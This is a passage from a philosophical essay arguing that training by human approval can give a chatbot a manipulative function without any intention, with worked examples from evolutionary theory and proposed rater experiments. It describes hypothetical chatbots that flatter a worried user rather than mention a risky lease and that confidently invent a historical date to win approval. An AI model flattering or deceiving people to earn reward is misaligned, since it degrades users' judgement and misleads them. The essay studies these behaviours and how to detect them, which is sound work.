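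Both readings exclude the sign as described, because no system predicted its effect and no process favoured misleading signs over accurate ones. The historical reading has more difficulty excluding the signs in a larger hospital. If hundreds of signs slip and the caretaker corrects every error he notices, after some years the remaining errors will be those that he tends to miss. This resembles selection, although no sign has been copied. Philosophers disagree about whether survival without copying can give something a function. Anyone who thinks it can needs another reason to deny that the signs are manipulative.

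### Purposeful influence without a plan

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, also wants to exclude accidental influence without requiring intentions. His *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) defines manipulation as influence that is aimed at a goal, where the purpose of revealing reasons to the target does not explain why those means were used. Manipulators want to be effective and do not care whether they show people any reason to believe or do something.

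Klenk interprets "aimed at a goal" in terms of function. One of his examples is the "roach motel", a website design that makes a subscription easy to start and hard to cancel. Its function is to lock users in, which explains why the design is there, and he thinks this can be true even if no person or group intended it. Recommending a next video likewise has the function of keeping people watching. Since that function has nothing to do with revealing reasons, the recommendation counts as manipulative.

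It is less clear what gives these things their functions. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), Klenk says that animals, automated systems and even simple artefacts can have goals, and that an artefact's goal may come from its use plan, which is roughly what people are supposed to do with it. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), he says that a recommender "wants" you to stay on the site in the sense that it optimises for this. His remark about the roach motel is closer to Wright's account, because there the function explains why the design exists.

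These ideas can give three different answers about the nurse's chatbot. Its use plan is to help people, its training optimises for approval, and its flattery may have survived because it swayed people against their better judgement. Klenk's definition therefore needs a theory of function before it can be applied to such a system. A selected-effects theory would be a natural choice, because he uses functions to explain why an influence is no accident.

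Some writers use "functional" for something that involves no history at all. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, offer a definition "from a functional perspective", by which they mean that it looks at effects and ignores intentions. A signal is deceptive if

- the receiver's action benefits the sender, or could do so,
- the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, and
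- that belief is out of line with the sender's own.

The benefit requirement partly serves to separate deception from the ordinary errors of language models. But the resulting definition includes the pharmacist again. If her customer infers from her grim face that he is seriously ill, it is rational for him to buy the stronger medicine, she earns more, and she believes that he has a cold. All three conditions hold, even though she looks grim only because of her tooth. To exclude cases like this, a definition that doesn't mention intentions may still need to refer to how the behavior came about.

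### Getting results by misleading people

Vladimir Krstić's account of human deception does use a history. He proposed it for deception between people in 2023 and extended it in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025). He takes a thing's function to be whatever natural selection, or some comparable process, recently selected it for. Someone deceives by means of a behaviour, in a particular context, when

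1. the behaviour has some further result in that context,
2. it brings about this result by misleading,
3. its function in that context is to mislead, and
4. because it has this function, it contributes to misleading someone.

The definition relies heavily on the distinction between function and result. A western hognose snake that cannot scare off a predator rolls onto its back and plays dead with its mouth open. The function of playing dead is to mislead the predator, and the result is that the predator leaves. Krstić thinks that a function is always this close to the thing that has it. He even says that the heart's function is to beat, and that the circulation of the blood is a result. Many philosophers would say that the heart's function is to circulate the blood, but deception involves a means and an end on either view.

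People who deceive on purpose intend both to mislead someone and to get a result by doing so. For example, a man who lies about an investment scheme intends to mislead his victim and to get her money. Krstić claims that people can also aim at the result without knowing that they achieve it by misleading someone.

His example comes from Renaissance Venice, where some women used an extract of the plant belladonna to dilate their pupils, because large, dark pupils were thought beautiful. Modern studies have found that people's pupils dilate most when they look at someone they find sexually stimulating. According to Krstić, dilated pupils made the women more attractive by giving a false impression of sexual interest. The women could not have intended to give this impression, because they knew that belladonna made them look better but not why.

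This example needs more historical support. The false impression given by dilated pupils must have helped to keep the practice going, but belladonna might instead have spread because fashionable women used it. Some people will also doubt that cosmetics deceive anyone. Still, the example shows how someone can settle on a method because of its results without knowing why it works.

The chatbot's situation is similar. A thumbs-up shows that the user approved of a reply, but not whether the reply won her approval by informing her or by flattering her. If training can give a system functions, it can give it a manipulative one even though nothing in the training procedure refers to manipulation.

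Krstić's later work gives an example that occurs within one person's lifetime. A man who keeps failing at his job blames his boss. This relieves his anxiety, and he may notice the relief without noticing that he gets it by misleading himself. If he blames his boss again because doing so soothed him before, the habit has the right general kind of history.

Sometimes the boss really is to blame, so Krstić assigns functions to behaviours *in a context*, as the capuchins' false alarms already seemed to require. Praise also has to be judged in context, since telling someone that she has a good head for business may be fair comment in one conversation and manipulation in another.

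### The full definition

Krstić's theory covers only deception. To get a definition of manipulation, we can replace "mislead" with the wider kind of influence that Barnhill and Wood describe, and keep the demand for a history. For a system without intentions, a behaviour is manipulative in a certain kind of context if and only if it meets two conditions:

- **Influence condition.** The behaviour shifts people's beliefs, feelings or choices in a way that bypasses or degrades their reasoning, or did so while it was becoming established.
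- **Historical explanatory condition.** The behaviour occurs in such contexts now partly because earlier instances had *that* influence, and a process of selection kept, repeated or copied the behaviour for that reason.

Together, these mean that the behaviour has a manipulative function. An intention can give a behaviour that function instead, as with the swindler's new story.

Because the influence condition is in the past tense, behaviour can still be manipulative when it fails to influence anyone. If users learned to see through the chatbot's flattery, the flattery would still be manipulative, just as the function of a heart in cardiac arrest is still to pump blood. The definition applies to the behaviour, not to the person it targets. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk treats what it takes to *be* manipulated as a separate question and answers it in terms of injustice.

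The influence condition does not require influence to be hidden. People caught in a roach motel, for example, usually know they are caught. Klenk borrows Barnhill's example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of freshly baked cookies. Buyers may know what the smell is for and still find the house more homely.

"Bypasses or degrades their reasoning" is the least settled part of the definition. Klenk objects that definitions based on bypassing alone leave out peer pressure and charm, which don't seem to bypass reasoning. Klenk also objects that these definitions include much innocent influence, because we often believe what people tell us, or follow a rule of thumb, without conscious deliberation.

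The word "degrades" helps the definition cover peer pressure. A teenager who takes up smoking to keep his friends may have thought hard about it, but the pressure has made him give their approval far more weight than he would on reflection. Believing a reliable colleague's testimony is usually good reasoning even if it takes no effort, so "bypassing" should not mean the absence of conscious deliberation.

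A rough test is whether the influence would work equally well on someone who had good reason to resist it. You would stop believing your colleague if she turned out to be wrong half the time, but the chatbot's praise works on the nurse whether the lease is fair or ruinous. The test is imperfect, since an honest photograph of an accident can frighten people who have no reason to worry, but it explains why we distinguish trusting a good witness from falling for flattery.

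As a more practical check, Klenk suggests comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A reply with that aim would have mentioned the lease.

### The good teacher

A mathematics teacher might try a dozen ways of explaining why dividing by a half makes a number bigger. Most leave the class unconvinced, and she drops them. Then she fills half-litre cups from a three-litre jug, the pupils count six cups, and they understand. This explanation remains part of her teaching every year afterwards because it changes what pupils believe.

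If the explanatory condition were enough for manipulation, and any influence on people's beliefs could satisfy it, the teacher would be manipulating her class. The red deer's roar raised the same problem in biology, because it is closer to fair warning than to manipulation. A history of successful influence shows that a behavior has a purpose and is not an accident, but good teaching and fair warning have purposes too, so the influence condition has to exclude them. The jug demonstration changes the pupils' minds by giving them a reason, and it would not have worked if the rule were false.

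A colleague of hers is sarcastic to anyone who questions the rule. He began by accident, on a bad day, and kept his method for the same reason she kept hers, because the objections stopped and the class started getting the answers right. He thinks of it as keeping up the pace. But sarcasm works by making pupils afraid to say that they don't understand, and it would have worked just as well for a false rule. His method therefore meets both conditions, whether or not he has ever admitted to himself how it works.

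The two conditions must also concern the same influence. The first teacher has a commanding voice, and one nervous pupil agrees with her without having followed the part with the jug. Her lesson has bypassed his reasoning, and it is in her repertoire because of its influence on pupils. But she kept it because the others understood it, so his agreement is a by-product and the lesson is not manipulative. The lesson would be manipulative if half the class had agreed out of nerves and she would otherwise have dropped it. Between these cases, it is unclear whether "partly" applies, and the definition probably has to allow for degrees of manipulation.

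Klenk would define manipulation differently. He discusses the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks such arguments will win her the election. Klenk considers her manipulative because she cares only about effectiveness and would use other means if they worked better. Under the two-part definition, her arguments are not manipulative because they succeed by engaging the voters' reasoning, though her willingness to switch to tricks is a good reason not to trust her.

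This disagreement matters for AI systems because a chatbot trained only on approval is in something like the politician's position whenever it answers. Training reinforced its honest replies, like its flattery, for the approval they earned. Klenk mentions the risk that his view implies that all generative AI is manipulative, which would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses. The two-part definition can draw that line within a single system. The same thumbs-up button may have reinforced both the flattery and an honest warning about the lease, but if such warnings earned approval by helping people see what they were signing, they are not manipulative.

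## Does training a model count as selection?

Under the two-part definition, a behaviour with no intention behind it is manipulative only if a selection process kept it because of its influence on people. For fireflies that process is natural selection, and for Joan's presents it may be the formation of a habit. A chatbot's replies come from an algorithm that adjusts a very long list of numbers. Someone could accept the definition and still deny that this adjustment is the kind of selection that gives things functions.

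Natural selection happens when individuals vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Reinforcement learning has something similar to each of these conditions. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it answers the same question in different ways. Some answers earn more reward than others. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the high-reward answers more likely, so later answers tend to resemble them.

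Some AI researchers use the biological terms themselves. In the training method of *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), a majority vote among a model's answers supplies the selection, and a bonus for unusual reasoning preserves variation. The method builds on an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each reply against the other replies to the same prompt:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

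Suppose the chatbot writes eight replies to the nurse. Two flatter her and earn a reward of 0.9 each, and six are candid and earn 0.6 each. The average is 0.675. Measured in standard deviations from that average, the flattering replies score about +1.7 and the candid ones about −0.6, so training makes flattery more likely and candour less likely. If all eight replies had flattered her and earned 0.9, each would have scored zero, and the model would have learned nothing from them.

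### Almost the same equation

Let p be the probability that the chatbot flatters the nurse, and suppose that its only alternative is to be candid. The average rewards are r_F for flattery and r_C for candour. Evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through populations, has a standard formula for this kind of situation called the *replicator equation*. It makes each type's share of the population grow at a rate equal to its present share multiplied by the amount by which its payoff exceeds the average. For two types this becomes

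rate of change of p = p(1 − p)(r_F − r_C).

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that natural-gradient ascent follows the replicator equation exactly if the model has a separate adjustable number for each reply. Ordinary gradient ascent changes a model's adjustable numbers in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Natural-gradient ascent does the same, but measures the size of a step by how much the model's probabilities change rather than how much the numbers do.

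Ordinary gradient ascent gives a slightly different result. A language model first computes a raw score for each option, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, showed that ordinary gradient ascent on these raw scores brings in an extra factor, which is the option's own probability. With two replies, their formula reduces to

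rate of change of p = 2p²(1 − p)²(r_F − r_C).

The extra factor is there because changing the raw score of a reply that the model hardly ever gives makes hardly any difference to its average reward. Rare behaviour therefore spreads slowly. With rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, the replicator equation takes 10 units of time to bring flattery from 10% to 69%, and 26 units if flattery starts at one reply in a thousand. Ordinary gradient ascent takes 28 units from 10%, but about 1,700 from one in a thousand. (The length of a unit depends on the size of the learning steps, so what matters is how much the rarer start slows each process down.)

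With more than two possible replies, ordinary gradient ascent can even make a reply with above-average reward less common for a while. Suppose the chatbot flatters 1% of the time for a reward of 0.9, gives a friendly and candid reply 60% of the time for 0.8, and gives a curt one 39% of the time for 0.2. The average reward is about 0.57. Under the replicator equation, flattery starts growing at once. Under ordinary gradient ascent, it shrinks at first because the friendly reply also earns an above-average reward and is so much more common that it takes share from both the others.

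This difference from the textbook equation doesn't seem to disqualify training as selection. In nature, too, success can depend on being common. Bright warning colours protect a distasteful insect best when predators have already met many insects that look like it, so a new pattern may die out even if it would have worked well once established. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* describes ordinary gradient ascent as a "warped" version of the replicator equation that still ends up concentrated on the replies with the highest reward. But if two flattering phrases earn the same top reward, the replicator equation preserves the ratio between them, while the warped version favours whichever was more common to begin with. Some of a trained model's habits may therefore be prominent because they were more common at the start, not because they worked better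 than the alternatives.

Both formulas also treat every reply as if it had a separate raw score. In a real network, all replies depend on the same weights, so rewarding the chatbot for flattering people about their business plans may also make it flatter them about their poems.

### From 10% to 69%

These formulas leave out RLHF's usual penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. With the penalty included, each reply's probability under the best policy is proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(reward/β).

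Suppose the starting model flatters the nurse 10% of the time, the rewards are again 0.9 and 0.6, and β is 0.1. Then

- flattery gets 0.10 × e⁹ ≈ 810,
- candour gets 0.90 × e⁶ ≈ 363, and
- flattery's new share is 810 / (810 + 363) ≈ 0.69.

A biologist could read this as a single generation of selection in which each flattering reply leaves about twenty times as many offspring as each candid one. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) gives the version of the replicator equation for separate generations, in which a type's new share is its old share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. The calculation above has this form, with exp(reward/β) as the fitness.

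The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, gives the same answer. It says that when offspring have the same traits as their parents, the average value of a trait changes by

covariance of the trait with fitness / average fitness.

If a flattering reply counts as 1 and a candid one as 0, the average value of the trait is p. The covariance is p(1 − p) multiplied by the difference in fitness, or 0.09 × (8,103 − 403) ≈ 693. Dividing this by the average fitness, about 1,173, gives an increase of 0.59, which takes flattery from 0.10 to 0.69.

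These figures describe the optimum, but an actual training run takes many small, noisy steps and may stop well before the optimum or never get close to it. The calculation shows which way the training objective pushes and how hard.

The match with evolutionary theory doesn't prove much either. The Price equation is so general that *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) uses it to cover natural selection, many learning algorithms and Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. For example, a detective who finds a muddy footprint multiplies the probability of each suspect's guilt by how well that suspect would explain the footprint, and then rescales. This is the same arithmetic as in natural selection, but it doesn't give any suspect a function. Because the equation describes how shares change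 without specifying the cause, the case for calling training selection has to rest on the causal process, in which the chatbot gives a reply, someone reacts to it, and the reaction makes similar replies more or less likely.

### One model and no offspring

An obvious objection is that natural selection acts on populations of things that reproduce, whereas the company has one chatbot, which has no young.

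The lack of a population is the easier problem. A model that flatters 10% of the time is statistically equivalent to a population in which 10% of the members always flatter and the rest never do. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the "population-policy equivalence" and credits it to Bloembergen and colleagues. On this view, ways of replying compete with each other, and the model is more like the place where they compete than one of the competitors.

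Reproduction is harder, because many philosophers make copying part of the definition of a function. The philosopher of biology Justin Garson argues against this requirement in *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (2016). He defines a trait's function as the activity that led to its being reproduced *or retained* more than others in a population. Neurons don't have offspring, but some last longer than others because of what they do, and he thinks this is enough to give them functions. He says the same about learning by trial and error. If an infant finds that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and so comes to cry piercingly, Garson thinks the cry gets a new function within the infant's lifetime.

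The infant is similar to the chatbot. Both come to repeat a behavior more often because of how people responded to it, and neither needs a theory of what its audience will do.

Garson thinks philosophers should accept selected-effects functions because they explain why a trait is there and allow for malfunction, and that a history of retention does both just as well. He does not claim that such processes resemble natural selection closely enough to share its name, and a review of his book *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews stresses that his argument isn't an analogy. If he is right, the questions that matter are whether people's reactions explain why the chatbot flatters, and whether its flattery can fail to do what led to its being retained. There is then little point in listing further similarities and differences between training and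 evolution.

Critics reply that Garson's theory gives functions to far too many things. On a beach, soft stones wear away and hard ones last because of their hardness. But nobody thinks that hardness has the function of resisting erosion, or that a stone that crumbles has malfunctioned. Garson first answered that the stones are not a population, since one stone's erosion doesn't affect another's. Karen Neander then imagined stones that wear each other down as the waves rub them together, and other critics suggested similar cases, such as a rockfall and a rock tumbler.

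In 2024 Garson therefore tightened the definition. The members of a population must now be of the same type and affect one another's prospects through their use of a common resource, as animals do at a water hole. Stones in a tumbler damage each other, but they don't share or compete for anything.

Ways of replying seem to pass this test. The chatbot gives one reply to each message, so flattery can make up a larger share of its replies to the nurse only if other kinds, such as candid ones, make up a smaller share. Calling the opportunity to reply a resource is a little strained, but no more so than in the case of the infant, who can cry in only one way at a time.

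The new condition also helps with the misleading hospital signs that survive because the caretaker tends to miss them. Whether one sign survives doesn't normally depend on the others, so the signs are like stones on a beach. (If the caretaker is so overworked that correcting one sign means neglecting another, the case is less clear.)

Brandon Conley instead takes the stones as a reason to keep the copying requirement. On his view, a retained item can still get a function from the mechanism that produced it, if that mechanism has a function of its own. Garson answers that requiring copies also lets in odd cases. He cites Kenneth Schaffner's example of a machine that duplicates any ball bearing that falls into one of its gaps. Smooth bearings fall in more often, only because of how the machine happens to be built, and eventually most of the bearings are smooth. It would be strange to say that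 their smoothness has a function. But Garson's own condition may not exclude this case either, because a limited number of gaps looks like a common resource.

A theory of biological function would have to address the ball bearings example, but a definition of manipulation probably doesn't. Its influence condition already excludes ball bearings, because they don't degrade anyone's reasoning.

Training may in fact involve copying. For Millikan, roughly, one thing is a copy of another if it shares some of its features and would have differed in those features if the original had. When the chatbot praises a user's business sense and gets a thumbs-up, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make that reply more likely. If the reply had praised her honesty instead, later replies would have been more likely to praise honesty. The copying is diffuse, since each reply moves the weights only slightly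 and thousands of others move them too. But Millikan does not limit copying to genes, and someone who shares her view can count this kind of training as selection without accepting Garson's view.

### Does it matter that the changes are directed?

Mutations in nature are random in the sense that being useful doesn't generally make them more likely to occur. Training algorithms, by contrast, calculate which change to the weights would improve performance and then make it, so training may seem closer to engineering than to evolution.

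In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) discuss teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what a mental state represents depends on its function. They argue that training is a form of artificial selection and that weights get their functions from their role in reducing the model's errors. They say the crucial disanalogy with natural selection is that the changes in training are directed, but that this "does not seem relevant" to these theories. In both cases, they say, optimisation creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

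The reply is brief and moves rather quickly from optimisation to selection. Goldstein and Levinstein say that training tends to retain the arrangements of weights that reduce error. But the usual kind of training repeatedly adjusts a single arrangement rather than selecting among rivals, much as a sculptor improves one statue with each tap of the chisel.

Reinforcement learning fits the description of selection better. The algorithm changes the weights in a calculated direction, but it can calculate that direction only after the chatbot has tried some replies and received scores for them. The replies vary because of random sampling, which doesn't depend on the scores they will get. Earlier training has made some replies likelier than others, just as an animal's ancestry makes some mutations possible and others not. So the variation among replies is undirected, and a process then favours some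 of them for their results. The directed change to the weights comes afterwards and plays the part of inheritance.

### What each stage of training keeps

The stages of training differ in whether they involve trying replies out or simply calculating an improvement. Between pre-training and RLHF, there is often a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*, in which people supply examples of good replies and the model learns to imitate them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes the training of InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI, which included this stage.

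Pre-training makes the next word in an existing text more probable, whether or not that word ever persuaded a reader. The model's outputs aren't tested on people at this stage. If pre-training selects anything, it selects accurate predictions, much as the engineers behind the forecasting recommender kept the estimates that matched what people watched. A model that has only been pre-trained may flatter people very well, but it does so because flattery was common in its training text.

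People's reactions may explain why a phrase was common in the training data. "Only two left at this price" spread among salespeople because it worked, so a model that writes it is reproducing something with a manipulative history among humans. Pre-training would have copied the phrase just as faithfully if it had never sold anything, provided people had written it as often, though they probably would not have. Anyone who thinks that copies inherit functions could say that the phrase keeps its old function when a model writes it. Even so, the selection took place among people, and pre-training only copied the result.

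A flatterer's parrot might pick up the phrase "how lovely you look" from hearing it often, and say it to visitors and furniture alike. If visitors start giving the parrot nuts for saying it to them, and it comes to say it mainly to visitors, the phrase has acquired a second history, in which the parrot's own use of it was rewarded.

Supervised fine-tuning counts as selection in some cases but not others. If the company's staff write the examples from scratch, the model imitates them, and the effect of its replies on users plays no part. If the company instead collects the chatbot's past replies, keeps those that got a thumbs-up, and fine-tunes the model to imitate them, this is selection, because customers' reactions determined which replies the model imitates. Imitation is then the means of inheritance. The name of a training stage is therefore a poor guide to whether it can create a manipulative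 function, which depends on whether replies were kept or discarded because of their effect on people.

RLHF is the clearest case. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) use it to argue that a language model's internal states can be about the world, not just about text. They think this requires the states to have a history that gives them functions connected with the world. They are less sure that training involves the right sort of selection than that it involves learning, but they note that on some prominent theories, including Nicholas Shea's, learning is enough to give states such functions. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next word, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. When raters reward true statements and penalise false ones, the model acquires the ultimate function of producing true statements, and keeps it even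 when it gets things wrong.

In a 2026 summary of their view, Coelho Mollo and Millière list training alongside evolution and learning as a source of selection. They still regard fine-tuning as the most straightforward case and are more tentative about text prediction alone. They think text prediction may be enough in formally constrained domains such as board games, where a model predicts the next move better if it keeps track of the position.

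Their argument is about representation, but it also applies to bad habits. If rewarding accurate replies can give a model the function of being accurate, then rewarding replies that sway people by flattery can give it the function of swaying people that way. It is hard to accept the first claim and reject the second, because the training procedure is the same and only the raters' reactions differ.

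A model can then have functions that conflict. The company meant the chatbot's replies to help people, but training may have given some of them the function of winning approval at the expense of people's judgement. Harriet Fagerberg objects to Garson's theory because it allows such conflicts. Garson considers them an interesting consequence, not a defect. He thinks the brain's reward system, which evolved to pursue things like food and sex, can in an addict also acquire the function of pursuing cocaine at their expense. Traditional theories allow conflicts too, because selection among individuals can favour a trait that selection among groups opposes.

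In the worked example, the starting model already flattered the nurse 10% of the time, presumably because of the text it had learned from. Approval explains only the rise from 10% to 69%. If training added flattering replies without removing any that the model would have given anyway, about 10 in every 69 flattering replies would have happened without training, and the nurse cannot know whether hers was one of them.

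A similar puzzle arises in biology. Zebras' stripes probably deter biting flies, and selection explains why stripes are common, but philosophers disagree about whether it also explains why a particular zebra has them. Garson doubts that it does, and thinks that statements about the function of stripes explain only why stripes are common. The functional account of manipulation can be read in the same way, because its historical condition concerns a behaviour in a certain kind of context. The condition can hold for the chatbot's habit of flattering worried investors even if nobody can say which individual replies are due to training.

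### A history borrowed from the raters

Someone could grant that RLHF is selection and still doubt that it gives the model functions of its own. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) takes this position against Coelho Mollo and Millière. He accepts that training retains some internal configurations over others, and asks what it selects them against. A frog whose eyes mistake shadows for flies goes hungry, so its visual states are selected by the same world they represent. A language model has no such contact with flies. Human raters who know about flies judge sentences about them, and a number based on their judgement changes the weights. The model's selection history thus "borrows its world-connection from the raters", and Cojocariu thinks that borrowed connections are not enough for words to refer to things.

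He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of words soon changes, because going outside without a suit would kill them. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone retrains it on text the settlers have written.

This may be a good objection to the claim that language models refer to air and flies, but it has much less force against the claim that their replies can have manipulative functions. A manipulative function is a function of influencing people. Although training connects the chatbot to flies only through its human raters, its replies affect those raters directly, so the nurse's rating plays the part of the fly. If she approves of a reply because it made her feel clever, the reply's effect on her has changed what the chatbot does next.

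Cojocariu also points out that nothing is at stake for the model. The frog starves if it doesn't eat, but the chatbot neither gains nor loses from the nurse's approval. Some philosophers hold that a function must serve the good of whatever has it, which would rule out a manipulative function in a chatbot. Selected-effects theories don't generally require this. They require that a behaviour persisted because of an effect, and Artiga and Paternotte's arguments about deception suggest that the effect need not benefit the deceiver.

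His point about borrowing does matter when the people who reward the replies aren't the people who receive them. The company in the invented case trains on its own customers' ratings, so the people who reward the flattery are also its targets. A more typical developer pays raters to compare replies to other people's questions. A rater reading the nurse's message has no savings at risk and no worry for the flattery to soothe. She may prefer the flattering reply because it sounds kind, and then her approval is no evidence that the reply bypassed anyone's reasoning.

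The distance is greater still when a reward model (a network that predicts people's preferences) stands in for the raters, because then nobody reads most of the replies it scores. If the reward model scores flattery highly because flattery won over the raters whose choices it learned from, their reactions still help explain the chatbot's habit, even though they may have been reacting to the same kind of flattery from an earlier model. But reward models also make mistakes. Suppose one gives high scores to replies that mention the user's name five times, although no rater ever liked this. Training will make the chatbot repeat people's names because of the effect on the reward model. If the repetition later wears down users' resistance, that will be a by-product, at least until users' reactions start to influence training too.

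## How can we tell what a trained behaviour was selected for?

A reply usually affects its reader in several ways, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which of them led her to approve. Suppose a company pays people to rate its chatbot's answers to quiz questions. One question is about when a certain town's bridge opened. The model has no information about the date, but it firmly and cheerfully gives the wrong year, 1887, and adds a paragraph about the engineer. The rater approves, so training makes such answers more common. She now believes the wrong date, but she may have approved because she liked the cheerful tone, took the length as a sign of effort, or had already guessed 1887 herself. The answer has a manipulative function only if training favoured such answers at least partly because they mislead people.

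### Flies, food or dark specks

Philosophers call this difficulty the *indeterminacy problem*, and they usually illustrate it with a frog. The frog shoots out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past it. In the wild this is often a fly, which the frog can eat, but the frog will also snap at an air gun pellet. Natural selection presumably favoured whatever in the frog's eye and brain detects its prey, but it isn't obvious whether the detector is for flies, for food or for dark specks. Snapping at a pellet is a mistake if the detector is for flies, but not if it is for dark specks.

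The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two problems. Jerry Fodor's concerns properties that always occur together. If every fly in a frog's habitat were a small dark moving speck, and every such speck were a fly, a frog good at catching one would be equally good at catching the other. The frog's history would then seem to give no reason to say that its detector was selected for detecting flies rather than specks, or the reverse. Karen Neander's problem would remain even if some specks were not flies. The frog catches flies by detecting specks, and gets fed by catching flies. Each step helped its ancestors survive, so each seems to be something the detector was selected for.

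### Selection of and selection for

The usual answer to Fodor's problem comes from the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, who illustrated it in 1984 with a child's toy. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes a version with three levels, separated by two layers with holes that are bigger in the upper layer. A child puts in small red balls, medium-sized blue ones and large yellow ones, and shakes the toy. All the balls that reach the bottom are small and red, but they get there because they are small.

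In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* red balls and *of* small balls, but selection *for* smallness only. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines the terms for living things as follows:

- There is **selection of** a trait if individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it.
- There is **selection for** a trait if having it *causes* individuals to survive and reproduce better.

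Two traits can therefore always occur together even though there was selection for only one of them. A polar bear's thick coat is both warm and heavy. Selection would not have favoured a heavy coat that wasn't warm, but a light coat that was equally warm would have done just as well. There was selection for warmth, and the weight was a by-product.

Fodor was not persuaded, and in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) he and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that when two traits always occur together, natural selection cannot select for one and not the other, because it has no mind to tell them apart. They accepted that people can separate such causes in other cases. If whisky with ice makes you tipsy, you can find the cause by trying whisky without ice, and then iced water without whisky.

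Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that biologists do the same thing with organisms. To test whether hearts were selected for pumping or for thumping, they could block each effect separately and see which change harmed the animals. If two genes always occur together, biologists can disable each one alone and then both. The experimenters have minds, but they are finding out what a mindless process responds to.

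This reply matters for training, which is just as mindless. The algorithm receives a score for the answer about the bridge but no information about why the rater approved. Something still caused her approval, though, and an experiment can help establish what it was.

### Blocking the influence

We can test whether a reply was selected for a suspected influence by blocking that influence, changing as little else as possible, and seeing whether the reply loses its advantage over the alternatives. In the bridge example, the company can give some raters an answer key showing that the bridge opened in 1902. Those raters will not believe that it opened in 1887, however firmly the chatbot says so.

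Suppose raters without the key approve of the confident false answer 70% of the time, and raters with the key approve of it 30% of the time. An honest "I am not sure" gets 50% from both groups. The false answer's advantage is

- 70 − 50 = +20 points when raters cannot check, and
- 30 − 50 = −20 points when they can.

The false answer therefore wins only by misleading people. If the model initially gives each answer half the time, and training finds the best policy with β at 0.1, the false answer's share rises to 88% without the key and falls to 12% with it. Some raters approve of the false answer even when they know it is wrong, perhaps because they like the paragraph about the engineer, but this isn't enough for it to beat the honest answer.

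The honest answer is also a check on the experiment. If the key had lowered approval of that answer by 40 points too, the likelier explanation would be that having a key makes people stricter.

The conclusion depends on the numbers. In each row below, the false answer gets 70% from raters without the key, and the honest answer gets 50% from all raters.

| Approval of the false answer with the key | Its advantage with the key | What explains its original 20-point advantage |
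|---|---|---|
| 30% | −20 points | Misleading raters |
| 60% | +10 points | Partly misleading raters, partly something else |
| 70% | +20 points | Something else, such as tone or length |

In the middle row, training would have favoured the false answer anyway, but less strongly. Misleading raters would still partly explain why training favoured the answer, so it would have a manipulative function, though this would be a weaker case. In the last row, raters without the key may well have been misled, but this did not affect their approval.

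Comparing approval with and without the key doesn't distinguish between every explanation. Suppose half the raters had already guessed 1887 and the other half had no idea. Without the key, 90% of the first half and 50% of the second approve of the false answer, which makes 70% overall. With the key, approval drops to 30% in both halves. The overall figures are the same as before, but without the key the false answer beats "I am not sure" only among raters who already believed it. Training would be favouring the answer for agreeing with raters rather than for giving them a new false belief.

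To find out whether training selected for agreement with raters, a company has to ask raters for their own guess before showing them the answer. Agreement could still be manipulative if it wins approval by making people more confident than their evidence justifies, but the company would need another experiment to show that.

Tone and length need separate experiments. The company could cut the paragraph about the engineer, rewrite the answer in a flat tone, and show it to raters without the key. If approval stays near 70%, neither feature mattered much. As with the genes, the company should also test each change separately, since two features may work together. A firm tone might not raise approval by itself but still make a false date believable. In that case, the tone is part of how the answer misleads rather than a rival explanation.

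All these experiments show what raters reward now, whereas a selected-effects function depends on what they rewarded during training. Biologists have the same difficulty with past populations. A company that has kept earlier versions of the model is better placed, because it can test those versions' replies on raters like the original ones. It could also repeat the training with raters who have the key and see whether the habit still develops.

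### Errors that merely come along

A false answer can mislead many people without having the function of misleading them. Suppose a chatbot tells users that people use only a tenth of their brains, because this myth was common in the text it learned from. Suppose also that raters who cannot check the answers approve of the myth and the correct answer equally often, 70% of the time. When given an answer key, they approve of the myth 30% of the time and the correct answer 80% of the time.

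The key again lowers approval of the false answer by 40 points, which shows that the myth had been misleading people. But raters without the key found the truth just as convincing, so the myth had no advantage over it. If the model repeated the myth 60% of the time before the ratings began, training on these ratings would not push that figure up or down. The false belief is a by-product of copying text. The experiment should therefore measure the reply's *advantage* over its alternatives rather than the fall in its own approval.

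The myth does resemble the hospital signs that stay wrong because the caretaker fails to notice them. Raters with an answer key would have trained it away, so it survives partly because its raters could not recognise it. But going unnoticed gave it no advantage over the truth, which does at least as well with raters who lack the key.

By-products can also become more common. A gene can spread because it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome, which biologists call *genetic hitchhiking*. Similarly, if raters liked long answers, and long answers contained more invented details, training would add more invented details even if no rater's approval depended on believing them.

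### When every step is a cause

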